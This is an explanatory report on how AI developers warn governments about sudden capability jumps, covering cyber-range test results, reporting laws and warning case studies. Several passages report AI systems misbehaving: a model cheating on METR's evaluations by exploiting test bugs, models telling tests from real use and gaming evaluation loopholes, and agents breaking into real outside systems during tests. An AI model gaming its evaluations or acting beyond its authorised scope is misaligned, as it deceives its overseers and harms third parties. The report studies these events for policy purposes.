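# How AI Developers Should Warn Governments About Sudden Capability Jumps

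## What is a capability warning, and why would a government need one?

A capability warning is a message in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tells a government that a capability jump has happened or is likely, what it could lead to and what decision it calls for. A capability jump is an improvement in what a model can do that is clearly larger, or comes clearly earlier, than informed people expected from the previous trend. Governments care most about abilities that affect public safety and the balance of power between states, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons or speeding up military research.

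Fast progress counts as a jump only if it is unexpected, and researchers disagree about how much of it can be predicted. A jump also differs from a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that a developer or regulator sets in advance and that triggers extra safeguards or reports. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A model that reaches such a threshold on schedule has not made a jump, and a jump can happen in an area where nobody has set a threshold.

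Developers have most of the information about new models, but most of the powers to respond belong to governments. A company can delay or restrict its own product, but it cannot order hospitals to repair their software or replace the ciphers that an army uses. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security figures, compares the present with the Cold War, when thinking about deterrence depended on technical input from nuclear scientists. In one of its examples, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The science of finding submarines would then overtake the assumptions behind the United States' new Columbia-class missile submarines before the last of the twelve was first deployed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that if recent models caught policymakers off guard,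 companies and governments should strengthen their channels for sharing information. Both sources speak for companies that would like governments to consult them, but governments do depend on developers for this information, because developers have the models.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, two OpenAI models showed what a capability jump looks like. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, ran them on its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to attack on its own. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short.

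The range, named Zero Energy, imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, the institute planted no weak route for models to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. Each model started on a machine with ordinary hacking tools and a network connection but no login details. Its goal was to take administrative control of the network's research section by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

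The test conditions limit what anyone can infer from the result about an attack on a real company. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally limit help with hacking. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Its machines had automated protection, but no security staff were watching for intruders, and one of Windows' stronger defences was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they could reach protected services without breaking through the outer layer. These conditions do much less to explain the gap between the models, since the older one failed on the same range.

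That gap may overstate the difference between the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. A pass-or-fail test can also make a moderate difference in skill look like the difference between never and always succeeding. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a sharp overall rise in cyber ability, but scores on short single tasks rose much less: from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

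The best reason to call the Zero Energy result a jump is that it surprised the testers. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### Where jumps come from

The most familiar source of a sudden capability jump is a newly trained model, as with the Astra models. This kind of jump can be tied to a specific model and date, and the developer can hold the model back while others prepare.

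Developers and users can also make an existing model more capable by training it further for particular tasks, giving it better tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Pruet and colleagues wrote that letting models compute for longer, a method that arrived in autumn 2024, brought an immediate jump on many difficult problems. They added that this method makes a model's limits harder to know, because a task that is impossible with little computing may become possible with more. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Such a jump can happen months after release, when many people already have the model, and an outsider may find it before the developer does. UK AISI said that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide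 could all improve on the Zero Energy results.

The remaining source is a discovery that somebody makes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and the same kind of work could yield a way to break a widely used cipher. Software flaws are a more common example. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported that AI was helping vendors find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. The danger in a discovery is the knowledge itself. Restricting access to the model does not contain that knowledge, and a rival with a similar model may reach it independently, so a warning has to cover who else knows and how soon others could find out.

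### Why developers know first

A company has a model for some time before anyone outside can use it. Staff test it during and after training, and many then use it for their own projects. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before internal use could begin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has a section on internal deployment. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would have the Critical level of cyber ability.

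Outside testers start later, and on terms the company sets. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. So one government body had hard evidence a few days before release, while the public got the range results two weeks after release. For GPT-6 Astra, almost three months passed between the system card and the published range result.

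A developer can have early access to a model without knowing everything it can do. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When a developer has to decide how to act, its tests have often failed to show that the model is safe but fall well short of proving that it is dangerous.

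### Forecasts, incident reports and statements of concern

A capability warning concerns a particular change in what AI can do that somebody has observed or has specific grounds to expect. Governments also receive several similar kinds of message about AI, including forecasts, which describe where a trend is likely to lead. For example, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), projects how the threat will develop up to 2028. The change described in a capability warning often makes such a forecast out of date.

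An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) described how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic techniques, such as reusing exposed passwords. Those events called for incident reports, but they are poor evidence of a new ability. Conversely, a capability jump may harm nobody for months, and a system that waits for incidents will miss it.

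Public statements of concern are even less specific. The chair of the G20's Financial Stability Board and China's top intelligence official have both voiced worry about AI and cybersecurity, but as Martin observed, the nature of the expected transformation remains unclear. Such statements can shift opinion, but they give officials little to decide.

Intelligence professionals divide warnings by how specific they are. Strategic warning is notice that a type of danger is growing, without its exact time, place or form. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a strategic warning about AI and cyber operations: "The timeline is not years, it is months." By November software makers were patching at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Tactical warning is notice of a near danger,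 specific enough to act against directly. An example would be notice that a named group will use a named security flaw against power companies this week.

Most capability warnings fall between the two. A developer can specify the model, the ability and the release date exactly without knowing who will misuse the model or against whom. The Zero Energy result is like this, and an official who expects tactical detail may wrongly find it uninformative.

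### The receivers

Four bodies are the most likely recipients of a warning. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests advanced AI models and deals with their developers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so warnings about codes and ciphers would naturally go there. UK AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which requires them to send it some reports. A fifth possibility is a clearinghouse, a single office that receives reports, sorts them by urgency and passes them to those who can act.

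### From detection to action

A surprising test result leads to a useful response only if six steps succeed. Someone has to detect the jump, assess what it means and send a warning. Then someone in government has to believe the warning, decide what to do and act. The process can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. In a hypothetical case where each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 53% of jumps would lead to action (0.9⁶).

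Delays add up in the same way. Lead time is the time between a warning's arrival and the moment when acting on it is too late. The developer shortens it by taking time to detect a jump, assess it and send the warning, and the government needs enough left to believe the warning, decide what to do and act. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argued that governments may be unable to recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strong restraint, but one of the paper's arguments is technical and fairly hard to dispute. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running a copy takes only a few, and no one can easily prove to another state that every copy is gone. For some decisions, then, lead time runs out when training ends, well before the model is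 released.

A good warning is credible (a sceptical reader has grounds to think it true), timely (it leaves enough time to respond) and not discounted (the reader gives it the weight its evidence deserves). These qualities take a different form at each step.

Detection is credible when a score reflects the model's real ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, struggled to establish this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules of the task. It did so more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same set-up, and the final measurement depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Testing is timely if it happens before staff use the model widely. Discounting at this stage means that the people who see a strange score dismiss it as a glitch.

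Assessment means judging what a test score implies about the real world, and developers often need help with it. Anthropic has described a joint project with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, which supplied expertise and physical equipment for more realistic tests than an AI company could have run. An assessment is more credible when people who know the likely targets contribute to it. It is timely if the developer gives a provisional answer while the slower work continues, as OpenAI did with its "cannot rule out" statement. Caveats should be given proportionate weight. For example, the lack of defenders in Zero Energy is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to real networks, but not to ignore it.

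When the developer sends the warning, its credibility depends on whether the reader can see the evidence and knows who stands behind it. METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published summary. Even if such a review changes nothing, it takes time and gives sceptics a reason to doubt the summary. The sender and receiver each need a decision threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the sender warns or the receiver acts. A warning is timely if it reaches someone with authority while they still have choices, and it is less likely to be discounted if it is sent separately rather than as an annex to a routine filing.

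Whether decision-makers believe a warning depends on their receptivity, meaning how ready they are to hear, believe and act on it. In an interview, one expert told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Officials find a warning more credible when they can repeat the test themselves, or when the developer backs it with a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive to take if the claim were false. They can believe it in time only if they already have some experience with the technology. Officials discount warnings when they suspect the sender's motives or have warning fatigue, which is a drop in attention or response caused by earlier warnings, especially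 ones people saw as false.

An official who believes a warning may still not act on it. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The official has to weigh the risk of a false alarm, a warning with no real danger behind it, against the risk of a miss, a real danger that drew no warning or, in this case, no response. To be credible, a warning has to connect its evidence to a decision the official has the power to make, and it has to arrive while the official can still make it. The official must not dismiss the evidence just because some uncertainty remains.

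The people who have to act on a warning, such as network managers and engineers, usually haven't seen the original message. They need an instruction from a source they recognise, time to carry it out, and a reason to put it ahead of the day's other alerts. On the day of the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. They may not do so. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose testers got into both targets. A water facility quickly noticed the testers and shut them out, but a government organisation received security alerts and failed to act on them.

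## What must developers tell governments today?

None of the main rules in force in December 2026 requires a developer to contact a government simply because a model has become much more capable than expected. The legal duties depend instead on harm, a set date, the amount of computing used in training, or a release. Some voluntary arrangements come closer to capability reporting, but a company can stay silent under them without breaking the law.

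The binding rules come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which has a voluntary Code of Practice attached. The voluntary arrangements are testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, a US federal framework for early access to models, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

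| Rule and status | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast | Unreleased models? | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents (in force since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, internal use (in force since January 2026) | The calendar | The same office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
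| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Incidents, and assessments of risk from internal use | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, notification (in force since August 2025) | Training that uses more than 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Two weeks | Yes, if the developer intends to sell in the EU | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
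| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A release in the EU, or a serious incident | EU AI Office | By release; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Only as release approaches | None under the Code, but the Act's fines still apply |
| CAISI agreements and federal framework (voluntary) | Usually a planned release | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | Before release | Yes, by agreement | None in law |
| UK AISI agreements (voluntary) | An agreed test | UK AISI | Usually before release | Yes, by agreement | None in law |
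| White House Accord (voluntary) | Findings of internal teams and auditors | A committee of the company's own board | No deadline for reports | Yes | None in law |

### California: incidents and internal use

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring,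 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a model that escapes and injures nobody is not reportable on that ground alone, though a short summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips gives loss of control as an example of a reportable incident. According to the statute's text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. It does not have to explain what the model can now do or how soon others might be able to do the same.

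The 15 days run from discovery, so the deadline ensures prompt reporting only if the developer detects incidents quickly. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack that its models had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state sued under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so a developer may face liability beyond SB 53's penalties. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

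SB 53's other reporting duty matters more for capability jumps. The law requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting "from internal use of its frontier models". This covers models that customers have not seen, but the summary is about risk as the developer judges it. A defence ministry might care a great deal about a model that could find submarines or break an old cipher, yet the developer could reasonably conclude that using the model in-house endangers nobody.

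A developer can also create a stricter duty for itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the law, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections. A large developer that puts such a promise in its current framework and then breaks it risks a penalty. It can remove the promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

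### New York, and the federal challenge to state laws

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it requires no reports in December 2026. Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended act closely follows California's. The most important difference for warnings is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The contents of the reports hardly differ, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More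 Closely with California* lists the same required items as California's act. The penalties are higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million according to Braidwood (2026), who runs a compliance company.

The federal government has tried to rein in state AI laws but had not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act by mid-2026. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bullock (2025), a lawyer who analysed the legal obstacles, described the order as substantially the same as an "aggressive and controversial" leaked draft. An executive order cannot itself override a state statute, which takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws,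 and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Neither step suspended SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still described Congress as considering how to proceed.

States could also agree to let federal rules replace their own reporting requirements. New York's new office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If a suitable federal standard existed, a developer could then report once, to the federal government.

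### The European Union: computing power and release

Of the government bodies most likely to receive a capability warning, only the EU AI Office has a legal right to reports from developers. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the conditions for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or after the developer learns that it will. The law presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends.

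That makes it the earliest of the mandatory reports, but it contains little information about what a model can do, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in ability. Gains made after training also need not trigger a new notice. The Act's duties apply to developers that place models on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe should therefore notify early, while one that intends to keep a model in-house has a good argument that it owes no notice.

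The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act's safety duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. By the time they release a model, signatories give the AI Office a "Model Report" containing their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Their first report on a serious incident is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code counts theft of a model's weights as a breach even if it injures nobody, a case that SB 53's incident rule leaves out.

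A less prominent part of the Code comes close to strategic warning. Signatories must estimate in their safety frameworks when they expect to build a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have. The AI Office also receives these frameworks and can later compare the estimates with what happened.

The Commission's power to fine general-purpose model developers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves.

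### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US federal government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests on biological and cyber threats and on self-replication. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order would have covered unreleased models, but as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, it never required companies to run particular evaluations or report that particular capabilities had emerged.

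Agreements have since taken its place. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. UK AISI works in a similar way, and its four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before release show what such access can produce. Government testers with access to a model can find a jump themselves instead of relying on the company's account. But pre-release testing comes late if the company has already used the model internally for months.

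The newest federal arrangement is meant to start earlier. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision on a model still under development, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, not for reports about models. It has no comparable provision for measuring biological or military research abilities, and it rules out any mandatory licence.

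The agencies finished this framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. Because the framework is secret, a developer outside the process cannot tell what the government wants to be warned about, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone reported it.

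Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner points out that OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch and then limited the launch at its request, two weeks after the government had restricted two Anthropic models. This is good evidence that large developers now feel pressure to talk to the government before a release, but weaker evidence that they have a duty to report a capability jump in a model they don't plan to release, because the government's leverage in these cases came from its influence over the launch.

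### The White House Accord

The Accord comes closest to requiring developers to watch for jumps. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. None of these layers includes reporting to the government. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

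In early December the companies agreed on deadlines. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by then (quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord could still improve warnings indirectly, because a board that has read an auditor's finding about a dangerous new ability will find it harder to claim later that the company did not know.

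### A jump with no harm and no release

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a large Californian developer finds that a model still in testing can break into well-defended company networks, which its predecessor could not do at all. Nobody has been harmed. The company does not plan to release the model but wants its own researchers to use it. It has signed the Accord and the EU Code, has agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, and sent its latest quarterly summary to California on 30 November.

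SB 53's incident rule does not apply, because a test result is not an incident. If the model had deceived its developers to evade monitoring during ordinary work, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have to report by 22 December. The RAISE Act takes effect in January, but its 72-hour rule will not apply either, for the same reason.

In Europe, the company may already have notified the Commission of the model's computing power, if it once planned to sell the model there, but that notice would not cover the jump. The Model Report is not due until release, and the model has no release date. The company could contact CAISI and UK AISI through its agreements with them, or ask the NSA to assess the model now under the June framework. Neither the framework nor the publicly described purpose of the agreements requires it to do so. Under the Accord, the board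 committee should eventually learn of the jump, perhaps in late January.

That leaves SB 53's internal-use summary. If the company keeps to a three-month schedule, the summary is due on 28 February 2027, 83 days after the discovery. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 only 75 days apart, so the company could have a still more capable model by then. If the discovery had come just before a summary was due, the wait would have been a few days. If jumps occur at random times, the average wait on a quarterly schedule is about six weeks.

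Even then, the summary goes to a state emergency office with no special role in national cyber defence. California may pass incident reports to the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but this is a summary of risk from internal use, not an incident report. The company could also satisfy the rule with a document that concentrates on its safeguards and barely mentions the new ability. A national government would hear of the jump before March only if the company volunteered the information or an employee reported it under the law's whistleblower protections.

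### From incident reports to capability reports

Lawmakers had reasons to start with incidents, which developers and regulators can usually date and investigate. A surprising test score may only reflect a faulty test. A duty to report every "significant" improvement would also face the objection Hochul raised to vague obligations. Companies would either flood the regulator with reports or argue that nothing they had seen was significant enough.

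Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a more precise version of the duty. The proposal is for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, but its reporting rules would suit private developers too. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The thresholds for reporting would be well below the level of unacceptable risk, to leave time to respond. California law already includes the regular interval, and EU law includes the computing threshold. Neither includes the list of abilities, which would have triggered a report on the day of the test in the invented case.

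A list still misses any ability that nobody thought to put on it. The forecasts in the EU Code could help fill this gap because they record what a company expects. If a company has told the AI Office that it expects to reach a certain risk tier in 2028 and a model gets there in 2026, a rule could require it to report the result within days. The same rule could cover any result that comes much earlier than forecast. Companies might respond by forecasting early dates for everything, so a regulator would have to check the forecasts against each company's track record.

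The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, addresses the more immediate problem of overlapping rules in its report *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The report offers one standard for reporting on internal use that would serve SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. Developers would not have to write up the same risks in three ways, and officials in Sacramento, New York and Brussels could compare the reports they receive. A common format would make reports easier to read but would not make them arrive sooner unless it included a capability trigger. The standard would be a natural place to add one, because developers would need only one procedure for all three sets of rules.

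## What happened when developers warned governments in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026, developers warned governments about three dangerous AI abilities: helping people make biological weapons, hacking without human guidance, and finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. No law required these warnings. Company documents and official statements show what the developers announced and most of what governments did in public. The evidence of what governments privately asked of the companies is weaker because most of it comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources.

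### Biological threats, 2025

OpenAI published the earliest notice on 25 February 2025, in the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and that it expected them to be able to do so soon. Under OpenAI's rules, that ability would put a model in the "High" risk category. This was a clear strategic warning, but it appeared in a technical document that few ministers would read.

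Anthropic followed on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use in making weapons. The company had ruled out the need for these protections in earlier models. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model needed them. In one small trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

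In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* repeated the forecast for a wider audience, described the company's work with CAISI and UK AISI, and announced a July meeting on biodefence for government researchers and charities. On 17 July, ChatGPT agent became the first product the company treated as "High". This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no firm evidence that the new product could give a novice that kind of help.

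The February notice therefore gave readers just under five months' warning before OpenAI released a product that it treated as having crossed the threshold. Officials may have had longer, because both companies had testing agreements with the American and British institutes, and Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body in such a case. Neither company has published the date it first alerted an official.

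It is hard to find a government decision that the notices caused. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published six days after the ChatGPT agent release, told CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and called for stronger screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Both measures suit the danger, but biosecurity specialists had wanted DNA screening for years, and the plan did not present either measure as a response to the notices.

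Later evidence on whether the danger was real is mixed. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in the experts' own specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

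The trial is the best direct evidence, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished that it could have detected only a very large difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The companies had said only that they could not rule out the danger, and that was still a fair statement a year later.

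### Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that, because of the model's hacking ability, it would not make it generally available. Anthropic later wrote in a research post, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that the model could find and exploit flaws in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at".

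Anthropic gave access first to organisations that could repair the software. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to the Linux Foundation and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix as many flaws as possible before other developers built models with similar skills.

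Anthropic wrote at the launch that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but did not say when those talks began. Officials believed the warning. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting about the risk, as Bloomberg first reported from unnamed sources. UK AISI tested the model independently and reported that month that it was the first model to complete the institute's small simulated company network, in three of ten attempts.

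Some defenders used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, all in one April release. Elsewhere, repairs fell far behind. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

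That figure probably understates the repairs, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the list. Still, slow record-keeping is unlikely to explain such a large gap entirely. An early warning gave the most help to organisations that already had the staff to use it. Mozilla has paid security engineers and controls its own release schedule, while volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other programs depend on. Anthropic acknowledged in July that people were struggling to check, confirm and repair flaws as fast as models found them.

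The lead time was also short. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), a timeline published on 16 June, reported that Anthropic had by then released the model it had withheld, so defenders had at most ten weeks between the announcement and wider availability. Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* reported in late June that OpenAI was close to Mythos in cyber ability and that Chinese and Japanese developers had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

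### The June 2026 restrictions

By the time Stan's timeline appeared, the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict foreign access, but Anthropic responded by shutting off the models for everyone, according to Axios. Stan described this as the White House shutting the models down, which leaves out Anthropic's role.

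Anthropic's warnings may well have contributed to the controls, but nobody has shown that the controls would not have happened without them. Stan wrote that no company had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally", and the order of events fits that reading, since Anthropic spent months telling the public and officials that its models were dangerous before the government imposed the controls. But the column in Axios did not give the department's reasons, and officials could have formed their own view by testing the models, which were already on the market. The government was also in open conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

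The link is much clearer for OpenAI. On 24 June, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Altman said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request grew out of talks with the White House's cyber and science policy offices. Conner noted that OpenAI had shown the government the model's abilities before launch, so in this case the government responded to a developer's disclosure by limiting that developer's sales.

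Stan said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials were improvising because the federal framework for assessing models was not ready until August. Neither company could have known beforehand which test results would lead to a restriction or how long one would last.

### Cryptography: the private reports

Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that are practically impossible to solve without a secret key. If someone finds a shortcut, every system that uses the affected method immediately becomes weaker. A software patch cannot fix the underlying mathematics, so the usual remedy is to switch to a different method, which can take years.

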